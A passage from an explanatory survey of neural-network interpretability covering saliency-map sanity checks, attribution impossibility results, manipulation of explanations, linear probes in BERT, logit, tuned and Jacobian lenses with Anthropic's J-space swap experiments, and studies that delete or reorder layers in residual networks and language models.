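Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so any two maps share many zeros. If the signs are also dropped, the correlation between maps made before and after randomising the weights is close to 1. Excluding the black pixels lowers it to about 0.4, which is what multiplying random numbers by the image would give,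 and restoring the signs then lowers it to 0. The scores therefore depend on the weights, but a person looking at the map may see only the digit's outline.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointing out that if an image contains a single object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They built tasks where it was known which part of the image determined the label. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on training. The two networks differed in all their layers, though, so this result doesn't show that the maps depend on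 the later layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a map of pure noise scores very well on these checks because it never resembles the map made before randomisation. They also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, so a region they don't respond to, such as the smooth surface of a lake, remains irrelevant. In a residual network, randomising one layer left many of the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either. When they blurred image regions in the order the maps ranked them, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient methods did.

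Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, and failing it matters most when the randomised weights greatly affected the output. Recent work mostly treats the test this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the results more stable.

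### Why some maps don't depend on later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity in most of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, and explained why it occurs in the version of LRP above. Each backward step multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

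A small invented example shows why. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. To explain the answer "cat", we start with all the relevance on the first output neuron, and for "dog" we start with all of it on the second. One layer down, the splits are 70/30 and 30/70. After two layers they are 58/42 and 42/58, and after five they are about 50.5/49.5 and 49.5/50.5. The maps for "cat" and "dog" are now nearly the same, even though the output layer is meant to distinguish between the two answers. Negative values can prevent this blending because they let contributions cancel.

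In the image network VGG-16, this version of LRP gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not have this problem. Neither did a version of LRP that keeps negative contributions, but in ordinary ReLU networks that version is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that maps for images change when the weights are randomised if the method does not modify the gradient rules.

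Sixt and colleagues also corrected part of the earlier result. A bug had made guided backpropagation maps stay identical even when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the early layers, but the maps really were insensitive to randomising the later layers.

This is compatible with the good scores that Binder and colleagues reported. Photographs in the standard collections usually have one main object, and blurring it will lower the correct class's score even if the map that located it would have been the same for any class. Some LRP versions also treat the last layers differently, which makes their maps depend partly on those layers again. Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 this mostly rescaled broad regions of the map and left its fine detail unchanged.

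The backward projection that Zeiler and Fergus used to picture hidden units is also among the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel suggesting that this method and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image. Some of the fine detail in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of dog faces may therefore come from the photographs rather than from what the unit had learned.

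### A theorem about complete and linear methods

SHAP and integrated gradients don't have this problem with later layers, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a different limit that covers both. Suppose we want to know which of two behaviours a network has when one feature moves a short distance from its current value. For example, does the output rise or fall? We have only the attribution scores, and may use any rule we like to decide between the two. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest chance of being right across all networks with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Then:

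specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The theorem requires the method to be complete and linear, where linear means that if the output is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. At least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input. The networks must be varied enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

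With a single feature and a single baseline, completeness alone fixes the score at F(x) − F(x′), which doesn't depend on the slope at x. For example, if we hold x₂ at 0, the sum network outputs ½ at both x₁ = ½ and x₁ = 1½, so x₁ gets a score of ½ at both points. But raising x₁ slightly raises the output at the first point and lowers it at the second. The proof applies the same idea to different networks at one point. It keeps the function fixed near x and changes it farther away to give the score any desired value.

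This result concerns guarantees across a whole class of networks, and attribution methods could work better on trained networks than in the worst case. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests used single pixels, while most people use maps to find regions.

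Despite the theorem, all the common methods work on linear models, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. One can also change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for ten pixels that might contain a watermark, in networks whose output can't change faster than their input. About 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of cases where changing the pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%.

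*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that some can be predicted from others. For example, if income and tax paid carry the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one.

### Changing the map without changing the answer

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely noticeable changes to photographs so that the attribution map matched a target they chose. A picture of a dog could produce the map of a cat. This worked for all six methods they tried, including integrated gradients and LRP, while the predicted class stayed the same and the network's outputs barely changed. They trace the problem to sharp bends in the surface of constant network output, where the gradient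 can change direction quickly. Smoothing the bends when computing the map made manipulation much harder.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, left the inputs alone and changed the network. Their simplest example is a model that decides on loans using a weight of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, and so discriminates openly. The bank adds tax paid as a third feature, where tax is always 0.4 times income. It then adds this term to the model's total:

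1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is 0 for every real applicant, so it changes no decisions. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender appear irrelevant.

The new gradient is a correct derivative, but it describes what would happen if someone's income rose and their tax didn't, which never occurs in the data. If income rises by 1 and tax by 0.4, the total changes by 400.1 − 400 = 0.1, as before. Anders and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the part of the map that lies along directions in which real data vary. Those directions are much harder to find for images than in this example.

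They proved that similar manipulation is possible for any classifier whose data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, as photographs presumably do. Training fixes the network's behaviour on the data but leaves most other directions undetermined. Much of an ordinary gradient map may therefore reflect directions that training never constrained, even if nobody has manipulated the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats manipulability as a symptom of underspecification, meaning that the questions a map is meant to answer do not determine the map. If they did, any change to the network that preserved the answers would also preserve the map.

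### Narrow questions and independent checks

Attribution is easier to defend when the question is narrow and someone checks the answer by experiment. The obvious check is to delete an input. On the exclusive-or task, setting either input of (1, 1) to 0 changes the output, which reveals the dependence that integrated gradients did not show. For images, researchers delete pixels in order of their scores and record how quickly the output falls, or start from a blurred image and restore the highest-scoring pixels first.

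The network's output may fall simply because a half-deleted photograph is unlike anything in the training data. To avoid this, Sara Hooker and colleagues retrained the network from scratch on the altered images. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation then did worse than a random choice of pixels. But the retrained network's accuracy shows whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to identify the class, and the original network may have used other pixels.

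Some recent methods do reasonably well on several checks at once. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tests a new method called FEI with deletion and restoration scores and with weight randomisation. As the researchers randomised VGG-16 from the top down, the map for the paper's example, a sea lion, lost the object's overall structure before it lost the low-level edges. That order fits the layer-by-layer story, although one picture is weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) builds an image transformer to be interpretable patch by patch. Its maps also changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports more modest changes for a new relative of LRP. After the researchers randomised VGG-16's last three fully connected layers, the maps still had a similarity of about 0.45 to 0.56 to the originals, where identical maps score 1.

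Even a map that depends on the weights may not help people notice that something is wrong with those weights. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants judged networks whose top layer had been reset to random weights. They firmly rejected these networks because the predicted labels were wrong, and rarely because of the maps.

*Interpretability in Action* (2024) is a good example of using attribution maps for a limited purpose. The researchers studied VPT, a network that plays Minecraft, and had already formed hypotheses about it by other methods. They confirmed that gradient maps for this network passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, then used the maps as one more check on those hypotheses. While the agent was chopping logs, the maps highlighted the tree, and from a distance they highlighted its leaves more than its trunk. This is useful evidence about which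 parts of the screen affect the agent's actions, and the researchers didn't need to treat it as an explanation of how the hidden layers recognise a tree.

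## What can be decoded from each layer of a language model

Researchers can also study hidden layers directly by recording a layer's activations on many texts and looking for a simple rule that uses them to recover something about the text, such as whether a word is a noun. If these rules work for grammar in early layers and for meaning in later ones, this looks like a version of the layer-by-layer story for language.

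### Linear probes

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. A linear probe for "this word is a noun" takes the residual stream h at the word's position and computes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for nouns and close to 0 for other words. The probe's accuracy on new sentences measures how well one direction in the layer's activation space separates nouns from other words.

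High probe accuracy doesn't mean the layer has added information. A linear probe for the exclusive-or answer can get at most three of the four cases right on the raw inputs, but it gets all four on the hidden layer of the sum network. The inputs already determined the answer, and the hidden layer only rearranged them so that a weighted sum could recover it. In a transformer, attention does bring new information to each position, because the stream there starts with no information about the other words.

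### The dispute over BERT's pipeline

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually processed text in a fixed series of steps. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the grammar, found names of people and organisations, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, 2019) used probes to test whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

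They located each task in two ways. For the first, they gave a probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let training choose the weights s(ℓ), which are positive and sum to one. The average layer under these weights is the task's centre of gravity:

Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

For the second, they trained a series of probes, where probe ℓ could use only layers 0 to ℓ. The gain Δ(ℓ) is how much better probe ℓ scores than probe ℓ − 1. The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

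Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

In the 24-layer version of BERT, the expected layer rose from about 3 for parts of speech to between 9 and 10 for coreference. The centres of gravity were much closer together, at about 12 for parts of speech and 16 for coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports in its abstract that the steps appear in the traditional order, but that the model often departs from this order on particular sentences.

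One such sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". By layers 2 to 3, the probes identified "toronto" as the thing acted on, but they changed its type from a place to an organisation (the team) only over layers 3 to 7, so a later step of the classical pipeline finished before an earlier one. In another, which begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes changed a word's part of speech from common to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, while its entity type went from a date to an organisation.

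In 2022 Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined this work in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation of layers inconclusive. They built a probe, GridLoc, that also accounts for a token's position in the sentence, and compared results across random seeds and rounds of training. They found regularities stronger than those tied to depth. They still found linguistic structure in BERT, but doubted that layer depth was the best way to describe it.

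One reason for caution is that expected layers are averages. Suppose a probe for task A gains 8 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 22, while a probe for task B gains all its 10 points at layer 5. The expected layer is 6 for A and 5 for B. A therefore counts as the later task, even though it makes most of its gain before B gains anything, and it gains nothing at layer 6.

### Decodable information may go unused

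A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In ELMo, a language model older than BERT, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second, so the layer that seems to represent parts of speech best depends on the score.

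Untrained networks provide another control. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that probes for grammar did surprisingly well on recurrent networks with random weights, but not when the probes had less training data. A network with random weights still passes on which words are in the sentence, and a probe with enough examples can learn the grammar from those words.

Neither control shows whether the network uses the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to find a property's direction in the activations, deleted that direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions. I think this is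 the most serious problem for any map of layers based on probe accuracy, because the model may not rely on the properties the map shows.

### Reading activations as words

Probes can detect only properties that someone thought to label. Lenses avoid this limitation by translating a layer's activations into the model's own vocabulary. After the last layer, a language model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get a score for every token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

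The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so a direction that means "Paris" at the last layer also means "Paris" halfway through. This is plausible for neighbouring layers, since each one only adds to the stream, but the design doesn't guarantee it across the whole network.

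In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues dropped that assumption with the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a linear map (with an added constant) to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. This allows the coordinates to change with depth, as long as one such map per layer can translate them. But because the map is trained to predict the final output, it may produce an answer the model hasn't computed yet. If the stream contains "spider" and the model will later compute "8" from it, the map may already output "8".

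Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way. Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, is the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add to the stream. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final stream when one number at layer ℓ changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards:

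Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The reading replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. The average includes later positions, so a word can rank highly without being the next word, as long as the activation tends to make the model produce it at some point. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate this general tendency from the activation's effect in one particular text. But it can also hide effects. For example, if a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the two effects cancel out in the average.

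Neel Nanda explains why derivatives might work better than a trained map in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. A trained map picks up everything that usually follows from the current activation, including conclusions the model hasn't computed yet. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further computation, so the result is closer to what the stream contains now. Nanda also points out that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting later positions.

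### Three bands of layers

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". They then read the layers at the fragment "ook" in "crookedly". With increasing depth, the top words in these readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers they switched to "edly", the next piece of the sentence.

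Across many texts, Gurnee and colleagues found three bands. They number depth from 0 to 100, whatever the model's actual number of layers.

| Band | Depth | Does the top word persist across nearby positions? | Do the top words include the model's next word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 to about 38 | About as much as chance | Almost never |
| Middle | About 38 to 92 | Much more than chance | Sometimes, and slowly more often |
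| Late | About 92 to 100 | Falls back towards chance | Rises steeply |

Readings in the early band are mostly noise. In the middle band they correspond to things like the topic of a passage or a step in a calculation, and in the late band they track what the model is about to output. The lens's geometry also divides into three blocks at about these depths. However, Gurnee and colleagues note that looking at only 25 layers makes the boundaries seem sharper, and that some models change more gradually.

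All these measurements use the lens, so the early band might just be where the lens fails. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with blends of two countries' input vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the blend. From about depth 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportion crossed a threshold. This suggests that something in the model does change near the first boundary, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether a better lens could read content in the early layers.

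### Swapping and suppressing what the lens finds

For each token, the lens gives a direction in the stream at each layer. This lets researchers test whether the model uses what the lens shows. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues express part of the stream as an amount of each direction and exchange the amounts. If the amounts are 5 and 0, the new stream is:

h′ = h − 5v(spider) + 5v(ant)

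Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle-band readings although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, which leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, the model answers "6".

On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new step in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the swap doesn't work just because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depths.

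Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. They built a kind of probe for each middle step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the steps. They then split the probe's direction into a sum of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. Sums of a few lens directions make up what they call the J-space. The J-space part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed. Most of what this probe detected therefore had little direct effect on the answer, which is the problem amnesic probing had found in BERT.

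Further trials tested whether different tasks use the same direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the example of swapping "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, and doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. In most of the failures, the original concept had been weak in the lens before the swap.

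Swapping content had no effect on some other tasks. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in both kinds of task, so the same decodable content affected some outputs and not others.

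Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not affect where it broke its lines.

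To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, since removing those would have damaged the answer directly. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, as one would expect if the J-space normally holds the intermediate results.

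### Limits, commentary and a replication

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. The researchers can't make sense of some readings and don't know how content gets into the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer, so the lens leaves most of each layer's contents undescribed.

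The "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information in the human brain becomes consciously accessible when a small shared system makes it available to many specialised ones. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the paper a landmark because it gives them a version of their hypothesis they can test in detail. They are more cautious about how closely the model resembles the brain, because the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They also expected dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space consists of directions spread over ordinary ones.

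In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. The experiment with blended countries came later. They also thought 25 active concepts was too many, since people can hold about three or four items in working memory. In a follow-up with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words the model had already read were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Neither result settles whether the model is conscious, and Anthropic says the work doesn't show whether Claude feels anything.

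In another experiment that followed from their suggestions, the model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. In one task it then had to name the concept, and in the other it had to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction from the late part of the middle band made the model less likely to name the concept in both tasks. Removing the direction from the early part barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model name the concept by mistake about five times as often. The same word in the lens can therefore have different roles at different depths.

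Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed the lens from 25 short prompts. That seems to be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts work nearly as well as a thousand.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
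| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Bands of layers | Four or five overlapping bands, less distinct than in Claude |
| Questions with an unstated middle step | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planned rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Steps of an arithmetic problem | Did not replicate |

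Nanda considers the core claims replicated, and suspects that the failures came from mistakes in the setup or from Qwen's weaker abilities. He suggests that the questions with a middle step that Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that may be closely related in the model's vocabulary. These explanations are reasonable, but the three failed experiments are the most important ones for judging whether later layers build on earlier results. So far, the evidence on that point comes almost entirely from Anthropic's own models.

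The three researchers also found that on ambiguous lines, such as puns and scraps of poetry, the readings often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model recognise the wordplay less often, though removing them had little effect. This is preliminary evidence that the lens can sometimes show the kind of processing under way as well as its results.

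### Stages or a hierarchy

The evidence for coarse stages is fairly good. In Claude, the blended-country experiment supports the first boundary without relying on the lens, and Qwen shows a rougher version of the same division. Experiments that delete or reorder layers also suggest stages. But the deepest layers do not hold the most abstract concepts. The readings become more abstract in the middle of the network and then more concrete again as the last layers shift towards predicting the next word, which makes sense because a language model has to output a particular token.

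It is much harder to support the claim that each layer builds its concepts from those of the previous layer. The best evidence comes from an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, that Gurnee and colleagues gave to Claude Opus 4.5. The number 21 became the top reading at about depth 71, followed by 42 about eight points deeper and 49 only in the final layers. Copying activations between runs confirmed that these were the depths at which each number affected the answer. Later results seem to depend on earlier ones here, but their order comes from the problem, and 42 is no more abstract than 21.

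In the France swaps, several different computations used the same direction, which also fits a shared store better than an assembly line. In the middle band, the MLP blocks amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, so these directions seem unusually easy for later components to use.

The spider swap comes closest to a verified mechanism, because if the model gets the number of legs from the animal, we can predict the answer "6" before running the experiment. But the prediction is about a direction in the residual stream, so confirming it doesn't show which attention heads and neurons turn "ant" into "6".

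## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or repeated

If every layer builds its features from those of the layer before it, removing a layer from a trained network should make the network fail. Without layer 6, for example, layer 7 would receive layer 5's output, which lacks the features that layer 7 combines. Swapping two layers should do similar damage. Researchers can test these predictions without interpreting individual neurons.

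The predictions hold in a plain stack of layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Neurons in a plain layer have no fixed order, so unit 12 in one layer doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the next. Removing a layer would therefore scramble the input to the following layer even if the removed layer and the one before it represented the same concepts. Residual networks, including transformers, are a better test because all their layers add to one running total.

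### Counting the paths

Take a residual network with two blocks, f₁ and f₂, and an input y₀:

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

If f₂ were linear, its term would split in two:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀))

Each of these four terms is a path from input to output. One skips both blocks, two go through a single block, and one goes through both in turn. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. Real blocks are nonlinear, so the output isn't actually a sum over paths, but the count shows why a network might still work after losing a block. Deleting f₂ leaves two of the four paths intact, whereas in a plain stack it breaks the only path, f₂(f₁(y₀)).

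Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared a residual network of 54 blocks (110 layers) with a 15-layer VGG network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Deleting any single layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance level. Deleting one block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, apart from a modest effect for the blocks that shrink the image. The residual network's error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks, from about 6% with none deleted to about 20% with ten, and also as they swapped more pairs of blocks.

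They then asked which paths matter for training. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, fades exponentially with path length. Almost all of it comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, to keep the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network.

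A 110-layer network therefore doesn't need 110 steps in sequence. But a path of 5 to 17 blocks still has 10 to 34 layers, compared with AlexNet's five convolutional layers, so even the short paths have plenty of layers for building features in steps.

### Refining the same features

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offered another explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. Image networks of this kind have a few stages. Feature maps stay the same size within a stage, and between stages the network shrinks them and adds more filters. Greff and colleagues proposed that features become more abstract from one stage to the next, while the blocks within a stage refine their estimates of the same features. Deleting a block would then make an estimate rougher without removing features that later blocks need. Veit and colleagues could swap only blocks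 of matching size, so their results don't rule out a hierarchy of stages.

Suppose a feature has the value a(k) after block k and the value A at the end of the stage. If the blocks refine one estimate, a(k) − A should be zero on average, and its spread should shrink as k grows. In a ResNet-50 tested on 5,000 photographs, the average was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread shrank. The shrinking is weak evidence, because any running total tends to approach its final value as fewer additions remain, even if the additions are unrelated.

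Greff and colleagues give an example from another study that is easier to interpret. After the first block of a stage, the nine image patches that most activated one filter were six shiny highlights and three light sources. After later blocks, eight of the top nine were highlights. The filter had become more specific, but it still represented the same concept.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect refinement. If a block F makes only a small change to the running total h, the loss L afterwards is approximately:

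L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The loss falls when F(h), the output a block adds to h, points against the gradient, so training encourages each block to take a small step that lowers the loss. In experiments, block outputs did tend to point against the gradient, especially in later blocks. The cosine between F(h) and the gradient was only about −0.1 near the end of one network. That is stronger alignment than chance would produce in a space with many dimensions, but it leaves most of what a block adds unexplained.

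In two of the four architectures tested, the first blocks changed the representation greatly, and deleting them severely damaged performance. The last blocks mostly corrected borderline cases. Running the final block 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, raised accuracy on these cases from 43% to 53%. The test set contained only about 51 such cases, so the gain was about five photographs.

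### Rearranging the layers of a language model

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that language models also kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, without retraining, when the researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. From this and other experiments, they hypothesised that models work in four stages. In this account, the first layers combine tokens into larger units such as words, and the next ones build up features of the task and the things mentioned. From about the middle, the model starts forming predictions of the next token, and the last layer sharpens them by removing features that are no longer needed.

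In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes to the 32-layer Llama 2 7B but left its first and last few layers in place. They also tested BERT. The table ranks the changes by their effect on Llama 2's typical score across five benchmarks.

| Damage | Change to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Least | Run them all on the same input, average the results, and repeat this three times |
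| | Run them in random order |
| | Run them in reverse order |
| | Run them all on the same input once and average the results |
| | Skip them |
| Most | Replace each with a copy of the centre layer |

Running the layers in reverse order did less damage than removing them, so they still contributed something useful when they received inputs they had never had in training. Copying the centre layer did by far the most damage. The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layers depend on a strict order, and the second is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that the middle layers all perform the same refinement. The middle layers seem to do different things to a shared representation.

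Sun and colleagues suggest that repeating the parallel step helps because some layers contribute only after others have added the right material. There may be a simpler reason. Averaging M layers that share an input h gives:

h + (f₁(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

Averaging divides each layer's contribution by M, and repeating the step adds back some of what was lost. This would also explain why the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to M.

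The difference between reordering and replacing layers also shows up in newer models. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured how much each change shifts a model's predicted probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if they stay the same. In every case tested, exchanging two layers did no more damage than copying one over the other. For Qwen3-8B, choosing layers to delete by the exchange test was several times safer than choosing them by the copying test, but for Llama-3.1-8B the two tests worked equally well.

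In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that copying one layer over another changed the predictions by less than 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers. The exception was the first two layers, at 2.60. Every pair that included the first or last layer scored above 2.0.

### What deletion damages first

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tried to remove as many layers as possible. They found the run of n consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, deleted it, and repaired some of the damage with a little extra training. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of random guessing. This happened after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2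 and 20% in Qwen models.

Even where multiple-choice accuracy stayed flat, the models' error at predicting ordinary text rose steadily as layers were removed, so the deleted layers did contribute something. Accuracy can miss such losses because it changes only when the model's top-ranked answer changes.

Deleting any number of layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on two other tests: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Sun and colleagues also found GSM8K among the tasks most sensitive to changes in the layers, although HellaSwag was less affected in their experiments. In one of their examples, a model whose middle layers ran in parallel had to add up the cost of three sets of clothes. It set out the right calculations but got them wrong, giving 3 × $42 as $142 instead of $126. This fits the idea that arithmetic needs some operations to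 happen in order, but one example can't rule out that arithmetic is just easier to disrupt, since a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

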